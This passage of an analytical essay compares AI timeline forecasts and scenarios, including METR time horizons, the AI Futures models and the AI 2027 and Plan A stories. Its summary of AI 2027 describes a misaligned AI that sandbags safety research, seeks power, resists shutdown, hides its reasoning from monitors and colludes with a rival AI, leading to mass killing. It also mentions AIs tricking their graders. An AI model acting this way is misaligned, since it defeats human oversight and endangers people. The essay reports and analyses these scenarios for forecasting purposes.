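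METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people really take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This is tolerable when predicting a date, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace.

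A bigger problem is that METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Cotra, who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is well over a year of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

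One doubling of a model's time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability as another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because a model's horizon can grow quickly over the easier range without its ability improving any faster, a steeper line on METR's chart is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

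### Steady doubling or faster?

The calculations above assume that every doubling takes the same time. Lifland and Kokotajlo think later doublings may well be quicker. Lifland argues that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks feels much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, since someone who can run a century-long project has few skills left to learn. Also, an AI that could match people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady pace would never reach.

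The model that accompanied *AI 2027* in 2025 gave steady and accelerating growth roughly equal weight. Its target was a "superhuman coder", which can do the programming of AI researchers much faster and more cheaply than they can. Both versions started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In the accelerating version, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time of its predecessor, *n* doublings take

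T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The forecasters disagreed about the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months of work and Lifland at ten years. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the waiting times from the start of the simulation are as follows:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
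| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | ∞ | Never | 45 months |

With Lifland's threshold, the choice of curve moves the date by three years. It also decides how much the threshold matters. Under steady doubling, Jurkovic's and Lifland's answers are 28 months apart, and under accelerating growth they are less than eight months apart. (The full model then added time for the AI to become cheap and took some off for AI's help with research.)

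The bottom right-hand cell of the table was central to the most detailed criticism of the model, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. On the accelerating curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting value. Another reader had tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common date in the simulations was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035. titotal accepted that such a curve might work as an approximation over a short period, but infinitely many curves grow faster than exponentially, and titotal found no good evidence for choosing this one.

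titotal also objected to the inputs. The forecasters had fixed the 10% at a single value, even though few numbers affected the result more. They had also fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, despite the wide error bars on METR's chart. And one of their arguments for acceleration pointed the wrong way. They had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if the delay has been shrinking, public releases make progress look faster than it really was.

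The code did not always match the write-up. The "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially because the code added a speedup for AI's help with research. A second method relied on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Readers could easily think the method's dates came from a curve fitted to past scores, but the forecasters had adjusted them by judgment. A graph the team posted on social media also didn't show the model's typical path.

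Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped the argument about release delays and agreed to correct the descriptions and the graph. Lifland had already posted a revised model that treated the speed of acceleration as uncertain. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo still defended the general approach and considered the model the "least bad" one available. They conceded that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but Lifland found titotal's alternative less plausible. Without any built-in acceleration, they said, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but the chance would still be above 10%. By July, corrections to the model had helped move Lifland's median for AGI from 2031 to 2033.

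The model had much less empirical support than its charts suggested, as titotal argued, and Lifland agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust its forecasts. One reader of the exchange complained that a forecaster who picks a sensitive function and sets its parameters by feel might as well draw the graph by hand. That goes too far, because a hand-drawn graph would have given titotal nothing to check. Still, the model is more useful for showing what one must assume to reach a 2027 date than as evidence for the date itself.

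### Three routes to the Automated Coder

In December 2025 the team replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone. At that point, a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model projects the growth of effective compute, including AI's contribution to research, and estimates when there will be enough for an Automated Coder. At first, the only way to set that threshold was to use METR's time horizon, a method that the AI Futures Project acknowledged in its August 2026 update has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also still disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate.

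The update therefore added two more routes. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the modellers track uplift minus 1 and, in a simple version, assume that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months:

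log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of spring 2028, counting from August 2026. If the present uplift is only 1.2, the number of doublings needed is log₂(19 / 0.2), or about 6.6. These take 33 months, which moves the date to spring 2029.

The evidence allows an even wider range of uplifts. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these were too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4. Starting from 1.04 puts the Automated Coder in spring 2030, and starting from 4 puts it in autumn 2027, so uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today can shift the forecast by two and a half years.

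The doubling time rests largely on the same surveys. Employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 went from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to three and a half months because the newest model in the comparison was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had a sense that the doubling was slower. The surveys are also hard to compare, because the 1.25 is a median among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. The doubling time is still correct if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, but if they have become more enthusiastic, some of the reported growth is not real.

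The uplift at the milestone is also uncertain, but it affects the date less. It is 32 in the full model's median case. Kokotajlo used a lower figure because the model doesn't account for AI completing coding tasks in less efficient ways than people do. Using 32 would delay the date by less than four months. This low sensitivity is the main advantage of uplift over the time horizon, for which candidate thresholds ranged from 1.5 months to ten years.

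The third method extrapolates revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The modellers extend this relation and guess how much a company would be earning when it reaches the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The modellers expect growth to slow soon, so they use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold.

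Each forecaster assigns a weight to each of the three routes, with uplift weighted most heavily, and the model mixes the routes' distributions. All three routes gave similar dates. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied, and he took the similarity of the dates as some reason for more confidence.

The agreement between the three routes should raise confidence in their dates only slightly. All three use the same projection of effective compute, so a mistake there would move all three dates together. The same few people also chose the parameters for every route. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift figures. The agreement shows that the team's guesses are consistent with each other, which is much weaker evidence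 than three independent measurements would be.

The forecasters then adjust the output by hand. Lifland moves it later to allow for unnoticed mistakes. In 2025, for example, the older model gave December 2028 and he chose 2030. Brendan Halstead, another modeller, thought a 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. All these forecasts are conditional. Since August the team has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it.

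### Measurements and personal estimates

The inputs to these models vary a great deal in how well anyone can check them:

| Method | Mostly measured | Mostly personal estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Past spending, chip prices, efficiency gains on older tasks | Computing power needed; future efficiency gains |
| Time horizon | Present horizon, past doubling time | Horizon needed; whether doublings get quicker |
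| Coding uplift | Survey answers, METR's study | True present uplift, its doubling time, uplift needed |
| Revenue | Past revenue and benchmark scores | Revenue at the milestone; how soon growth slows |

The AI Futures Model gives the most weight to coding uplift, even though its present value is a personal estimate. The threshold for coding uplift is easier to estimate than the one for the time horizon. Past time horizons are well measured, but people can only guess the threshold.

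Revisions to the forecasts also combine measurements with judgment. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of the change came from new measurements, as METR had enlarged its set of tasks and three new models had kept up the fast trend. But Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, which at his new doubling time of four months is enough by itself to bring the date forward about six months in a simple extrapolation.

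The August update brought the dates only slightly closer. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At this later milestone, a company would choose automated researchers with no humans over the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for this milestone, giving it even odds of arriving before 2029.

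The cause was a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *前OpenAI研究员改口*, recounts. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined benchmark score. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Together, these give the speed-up due to AI that Lifland and colleagues used:

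1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

METR calculated the 1.9 from test scores, but other assumptions about how hard the test questions are gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. With the same 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be between about 1.1, which is hardly any, and 2.5. The 80% is a guess that METR called very uncertain. Outsiders can't do much to check it, because the public version of the report leaves out the evidence that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, which is one of the main steps in the report's reasoning.

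## What do the narrative scenarios say, and how are they written?

The AI Futures Project's models stop at milestones such as the Automated Coder. *AI 2027*, the story the group published in April 2025, continues until humans either lose control of the world or narrowly keep it. The writers therefore had to decide things that can't be extrapolated from trends, such as what an American president would do if told that the country's best AI might be lying. Other groups write scenarios to explore what could happen or to recommend a policy, so their stories can differ from a forecast without contradicting it.

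### From coding agents to a vote

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made algorithmic progress 50% faster, which means the company improves its training methods as much in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI.

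China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. Its leading company, the equally fictional DeepCent, is six months behind. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's next model, Agent-2. The story describes the theft in great detail. According to a boxed note in Manuel's copy of half the story on the Effective Altruism Forum, the thieves take the 2.5-terabyte file in 25 pieces from 25 servers. They send each piece slowly enough to avoid a suspicious spike in traffic, and finish in under two hours.

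OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 with Agent-3. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Even so, algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need computing power and each extra coder adds less than the last. The AIs then take over the rest of the research, and the speed-up grows. The dates below are from the story's main text and the multipliers from a summary by the AI Futures Project:

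| Milestone | Date in the story | Algorithmic progress, compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best engineer's coding, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 4 times as fast |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

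These multipliers exaggerate how fast AI as a whole improves. The writers attribute about half of normal progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, overall progress is therefore about

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

times as fast as normal, which the writers round to five.

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is misaligned, meaning its goals aren't the ones its developers intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. The training could reward honesty only where answers could be checked, and elsewhere it rewarded answers that looked honest. Agent-4 ends up trying to gain knowledge and influence and to avoid being shut down. It holds back on research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

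Agent-3, which helps monitor its successor, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research when random noise is added to them, as if they had been using part of their ability to do the work badly. There are other warning signs, but no proof. The human safety researchers describe their concerns in a memo, which a whistleblower gives to the *New York Times* in October. The government then sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, and the story splits in two at this decision.

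### Both endings

In the ending the AI Futures Project wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. China offers large concessions for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising senior officials. During 2028, both countries let their AIs run special economic zones where robots build factories that build more robots, and by the end of the year they are making a million robots a month.

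The United States and China make peace in 2029 by replacing their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Both countries' AIs are misaligned and have arranged the deal to serve their own goals. Consensus-1 waits until it no longer needs people, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the other ending, the company investigates. Researchers isolate several older copies of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions about its work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. This makes it worse at research, with a multiplier of 20 instead of 70, but it can't plot without someone noticing. The president gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50% and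 gives it some extra time.

China's AI is still misaligned in this version, and it secretly betrays its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. By 2030 the Chinese Communist Party has fallen, poverty is disappearing, and the world has a government that is obviously under American control. The scenario leaves open whether the committee that controls the AIs will ever give up its power. The AI Futures Project calls both outcomes plausible.

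The two endings have much in common. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and about four months later, in April 2028, in the "slowdown" ending. Both have a robot economy within the following year and a treaty that AIs negotiate for their own purposes. The main difference is whether the American AI has the goals its makers intended. Because change is rapid in both endings, someone who expects AI to change society gradually over decades must reject the happy ending as well.

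### How the team wrote it

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, more than a year before publication. He recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that Thomas Larsen joined full-time in mid-2024 and that Romeo Dean worked part-time on the computing and security forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

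According to the introduction to *AI 2027*, the team started from the present, asked what would happen next, and wrote a few months of story, repeating this until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over, many times. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which are wargames played around a table, and took comments from more than 100 people.

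The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo. When the project began, it was about his median for AI that could automate essentially all human work. He thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly needed to train it on those. By publication his median had moved later, but 2027 was still close to the year each team member considered most likely, and they kept it rather than rewrite the plot. They used the timelines model more to explain this choice than to make it. The takeoff model, which covers the period from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability, did help them decide how far apart to place the milestones in the table.

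The story isn't the output of a computer simulation, though the charts beside the text could give that impression. titotal's criticism of the timelines model weakens the published case for 2027, but it doesn't address the hunch that the date came from. This makes the date harder to refute, which isn't a reason to believe it.

The team chose the AIs' goals more systematically. They didn't know what the goals would be, so they listed the possibilities and used the one they found most likely. In it, an AI first seeks things like knowledge and power because they help with its tasks, and eventually wants them for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this only a 10–20% chance, but he doesn't think the deadly ending depends on it. He thinks misaligned AIs that run everything while people defer to them would lead to disaster in some way.

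How the AI reasons matters more to the ending than the biological weapons do. In March 2027 OpenBrain lets its AI reason in long lists of numbers ("neuralese") instead of written English, so researchers can no longer simply read its reasoning. The writers knew of no leading company that did this in 2025, and they guessed that it would become worthwhile by April 2027. They say that if AIs still reason mostly in honest English by the time they automate AI research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be "importantly different and more optimistic".

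The writers become less confident as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, they were largely extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They expected the step from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone at everything to take about a year, but found it plausible that it would happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. After October 2027, they were guessing the strategy of AIs more capable than people, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

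They wrote the second ending because they wanted to know what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem too sure of themselves. For a while they tried to write a version in which people had longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but they couldn't find politics that would plausibly allow it. The published ending needs a good deal of luck, and the AI Futures Project says it doesn't endorse that ending as a plan.

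### A plan in the form of a story

A year later the group got around that difficulty by no longer requiring America to behave as expected. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". Four of its six authors were among the five who wrote *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the American government makes only good decisions, while everyone else acts in their own interest and tries to cheat when they would benefit from it. Alexander, who wrote a little of it, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

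In one scenario, a president in the late 2020s sees that AI is getting out of hand and proposes joint regulation to China. China has reason to agree because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Neither side trusts the other, so they begin with advanced AI chips. Only a few companies design or make them, and most are in data centres too big to hide. The scenario estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to sites that both can inspect.

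From the early 2030s, the two countries raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they stop at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Guards, searches and slow internet connections keep these AIs inside their data centres, and other AIs watch everything they do. Huge numbers of them then work on making a safe superintelligence. If they succeed, around 2040 people give trustworthy AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

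The plan calls for a pause of about a decade because it treats both hurrying and waiting as dangerous. Arms-control treaties tend to break down. China might hide the remaining 1.5% of the chips, and by the plan's estimate, a secret project using them would need somewhat more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a university might eventually have the computing power to train a dangerous AI. Still, the plan allows a longer pause if the safety problem remains unsolved.

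In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave four principles for the plan: buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep the plan reversible. Computing power would continue to grow during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much. To preserve reversibility, the plan requires the countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal began.

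This is slow only by the group's own standards. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs and everyone lives well on a public dividend. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

The authors give a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. The authors still recommend it because they consider every alternative worse.

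One reader of the announcement objected that it left out the obvious possibility that the American government would take over the AI companies. The government has legal powers to do something like this, AI companies are unpopular, and the most drastic proposal may win in an election campaign. The reader also doubted that any government that believed superintelligence was coming would leave it in private hands. This is a fair criticism of the plan's chances, but it is a weaker objection to the plan as a recommendation, because the plan assumes from the start that America will make good decisions.

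### Five futures without odds

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios to help policymakers prepare for several futures at once. It charts them by how fast AI progresses and how far its development is concentrated among a few actors. Each scenario has two endings.

In "The Plateau", developers run out of good training data, and AIs learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. One company bets on an enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the result is disappointing, investors leave, and cheap, modest AI becomes part of everyday life. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research collective breaks that model's safeguards, and hackers use the unprotected versions to cause chaos. In "Big AI", agents are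 capable but still need supervision, and three American companies hold about 85% of the market. In one ending, the companies make the European Union weaken a law by threatening to withdraw their services.

In "Diplomacy", a serious AI accident pushes governments to cooperate, while "Arms Race" leads to either war or a long stand-off. "Takeoff" is the only scenario in which AI research speeds itself up until it reaches superintelligence. *AI 2027* would belong near that end of the chart.

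The Centre for Future Generations built the set using morphological analysis, which the British government also used for its scenarios of AI in 2030. The team chose nine yes-or-no questions from an initial list of 25. These included whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether a method exists to align AIs that people can no longer supervise, and whether at least 20 countries or regions have signed a binding safety agreement. Nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team threw out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised the storylines with comments from 20 outside experts.

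They considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it because they wanted readers to take every one seriously. Their selection method would have made probabilities hard to interpret anyway. For example, they left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI and no large-scale misuse follows. They said these futures weren't unlikely, but that misuse matters more for policy. The number of bad endings among the ten therefore doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

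The team chose the scenarios' numbers to fit the stories. The computing power of the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in "The Plateau" and 3.5-fold in "Takeoff". The scenarios also aren't independent of *AI 2027*, because the team took upper limits for computing power from its projections, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts.

### When a scenario can contradict a forecast

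A predictive scenario describes what its writers expect, an exploratory one describes what could happen, and a prescriptive one describes what its writers think people should do. The race ending of *AI 2027* is predictive, the Centre's set is exploratory, and Plan A is prescriptive. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is harder to classify. Its writers call it a forecast, but it is a conditional one, their best guess at how things would go if people kept control.

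Only a predictive scenario can contradict a forecast outright, and only on points where the writers say what they think is likely. For *AI 2027*, these include roughly when AI takes over AI research and whether its goals go wrong. A forecaster who doubts that the killing would involve a chemical spray doesn't disagree with the writers, who doubt it too. The writers also call the race ending more likely than the slowdown ending but give neither a probability in the text, so a direct comparison with the superforecasters' 0.38% would require asking them for their odds.

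An exploratory scenario conflicts with a forecast only if the forecaster gives practically no chance to something the writers consider plausible. Someone who gives "Takeoff" a 2% chance can accept everything in the Centre's study. Forecasters may find more to disagree with in what the team left out. The team rejected any arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic, arguing that governments wouldn't otherwise treat AI as a top security priority. A forecaster could well think this is wrong about how governments behave.

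Plan A's own authors give it a low chance of happening, so a forecaster who does the same doesn't contradict them. But they also say that without the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, a much weaker system, even on the assumption that it comes this century. Unless those experts expect governments to hold AI back for decades, the two groups disagree about what would happen without the plan.

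Essays can make the same sort of claim without a plot. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher like Kokotajlo, extended trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that automated AI research could quickly lead to superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite side. Readers can find a premise they reject more easily in an essay than in a story, where it may be implicit in a character's decision.

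## Are the forecasts and the scenarios answering the same question?

In *AI 2027*, AI becomes much better than the best people at every cognitive task in December 2027. The typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, gave 2050 for AGI. These dates are about 23 years apart, but they aren't directly comparable because they refer to different events and are different kinds of estimate. The first is roughly the writers' most likely year, while the second is a median that assumes AGI arrives this century. Adjusting for these differences narrows the gap in some ways and widens it in others.

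### Six targets

Most of the dates for advanced AI refer to one of six targets:

| Target | Work it covers | Standard | Cost | When it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people | When it is feasible |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people | When it is feasible |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times the cost of human labour | When it is on sale and most panellists agree that it exists |
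| Metaculus's AGI | Conversation, exams, programming, assembling a model car | Passes set tests | No stated limit | When one system passes them all |
| Automated Coder | Coding at a leading AI company | More useful than all the company's human engineers | Whatever the company will pay | When the company would sooner lose the engineers than the AI |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good as the best human experts | No stated limit | When it exists |

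Taken literally, HLMI and FAOL include physical work, so a machine that can't wire a house meets neither definition. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 thought machines were 17 years from being able to wire a new home. LEAP's AGI and TED-AI exclude physical work, and Metaculus requires only enough robotics to assemble a toy. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms must choose checkable criteria. This makes their targets narrower than the general idea of AGI, and probably their dates earlier.

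A system can do high-quality work but cost too much to meet some definitions. An AI lawyer that does excellent work for three times a human lawyer's fee could count toward LEAP's AGI but not toward HLMI. TED-AI is even more lenient about cost. Sarma and colleagues describe it as the capacity to automate almost all remote cognitive work "given adequate resources", so a system that only a government could afford to run might qualify.

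A company could also keep an Automated Coder or TED-AI secret for months, using it only for its own research. LEAP's AGI has to be for sale, and more than half the panel has to agree that it exists, so strictly speaking LEAP's experts were forecasting their colleagues' opinion of AI.

None of the six targets requires an AI to form and pursue its own goals. As Sarma and colleagues note, a system could do most economically valuable work without that ability. The deadly ending of *AI 2027* depends on an AI that has it, so even agreement on a date for AGI would not settle whether that AGI would be dangerous in this way.

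These differences don't always explain the dates. HLMI is harder than LEAP's AGI in most respects, because it covers physical work, allows no exceptions and has to be cheaper than people, so it should come later. LEAP's standard for quality may be higher, since it specifies a 90th-percentile professional and HLMI only "human workers". But the AI researchers' median for HLMI was 2047, three years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050, even though the researchers answered two and a half years before the LEAP experts and had seen less progress. LEAP's AGI also requires a product and the panel's agreement, which could delay it somewhat, but probably by less than the need to automate all the physical work in the economy would delay HLMI. Differences in the people surveyed or the wording of the questions must account for some of the gap.

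Changing the milestone shifts a forecast by more years if the forecaster expects AI to improve slowly. In *AI 2027*, only nine months separate the superhuman coder from superintelligence, so a reader who confuses the two is wrong by less than a year. The typical LEAP expert expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030 but expects AGI in 2050, so a reader can infer little about that expert's AGI date from their date for automated coding.

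### Every task and every occupation

In a single survey, AI researchers' median forecasts were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). That 69-year gap is three times the gap between *AI 2027* and LEAP. Grace and colleagues found an HLMI–FAOL gap of more than sixty years in each of their three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and they don't know what causes it.

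Differences in how the questions were asked may explain why respondents gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have taken FAOL to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

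Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs that respondents named are some evidence against this. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. If respondents had seen physical work as the main obstacle, they would probably have named more jobs like electrician and fewer in mathematics.

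The HLMI date is inconsistent with the forecast for one of the tasks it includes. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as a Millennium Prize problem. HLMI requires AI to do that task and every other, but its median date is three years earlier. Different people answered the two questions, and each forecast is a group average, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, people seem to have answered the question about "every task" from a general impression of AI's progress, and the one about "every occupation" by thinking about hard cases.

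The gap is much smaller at the early end, where the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. For someone who mainly wants to know whether advanced AI could come soon, the choice between the two questions matters less than their medians suggest.

### The most likely year and the median

As Lifland told Filan, *AI 2027* is set in or near its writers' most likely year, and such a date can be far from a median. Suppose the delay from the start of 2025 until AGI follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that rises quickly and has a long tail of late dates. Let the median delay be five years and the spread, σ, be 0.8. Then:

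mode = 5 × e^(−0.8²) ≈ 2.6 years, or August 2027

median = 5 years, or the start of 2030

mean = 5 × e^(0.8² / 2) ≈ 6.9 years, or late 2031

A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly set a story in 2027 and answer a survey with 2030. They would consider 2027 the most likely calendar year for AGI, but with a probability of only about 14%. They would also see a 79% chance that AGI comes after August 2027.

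Greater uncertainty makes the most likely date earlier. With the median held at five years, raising σ to 1.2 moves the mode to early 2026, while lowering it to 0.4 moves the mode to spring 2029. An early date in a story may therefore reflect wide uncertainty as much as confidence in fast progress.

The same kind of curve roughly fits the LEAP experts' answers. Counting from 2026, their quartiles and median are 13, 24 and 39 years away, which implies a σ of about 0.81:

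24 × e^(−0.81²) ≈ 12 years

If the typical LEAP expert wrote a story set in their most likely year for AGI, it would take place around 2038. This date is approximate because the experts gave only three points on their probability distributions, and the lognormal shape is an assumption.

Comparing most likely years cuts the gap with *AI 2027* from 23 years to about 11. Comparing medians cuts it only to 19, because Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 when the scenario came out and the LEAP experts' median was 2050. The forecasts disagree whichever statistic is used, but the choice can make the gap look about twice as large.

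### What each date assumes

People often quote a forecast date without the condition it depends on. Grace and colleagues' HLMI date is conditional on science continuing undisrupted, and LEAP's 2050 is conditional on AGI coming before 2100. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Each condition excludes some futures in which AI comes late or never, which makes the date earlier.

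Before August, it was unclear what the AI Futures Project was forecasting. Its supplementary notes implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some were explicitly assuming no such delays. This makes their older dates hard to compare with those from LEAP, whose panellists have to forecast what will actually happen, including any regulation or war that holds AI back.

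The size of the correction depends on how likely a slowdown is. Plan A, several of whose writers also work on these forecasts, gave a plan of that kind a 5–20% chance of happening. If such a plan were the only thing that could delay AI, and it always pushed the milestone past the forecast date, a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by that date would fall to between 40% and 47.5%. That would move the median only modestly. Someone who expects heavy regulation or a collapse in investment would have to make a larger correction.

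LEAP's figures allow a more definite calculation. The typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100, and allowing for it moves the quartiles as well as the median:

| Unconditional chance | Chance if AGI comes by 2100 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31.25% | About 2042 |
| 50% | 62.5% | About 2057 |
| 75% | 93.75% | About 2090 |

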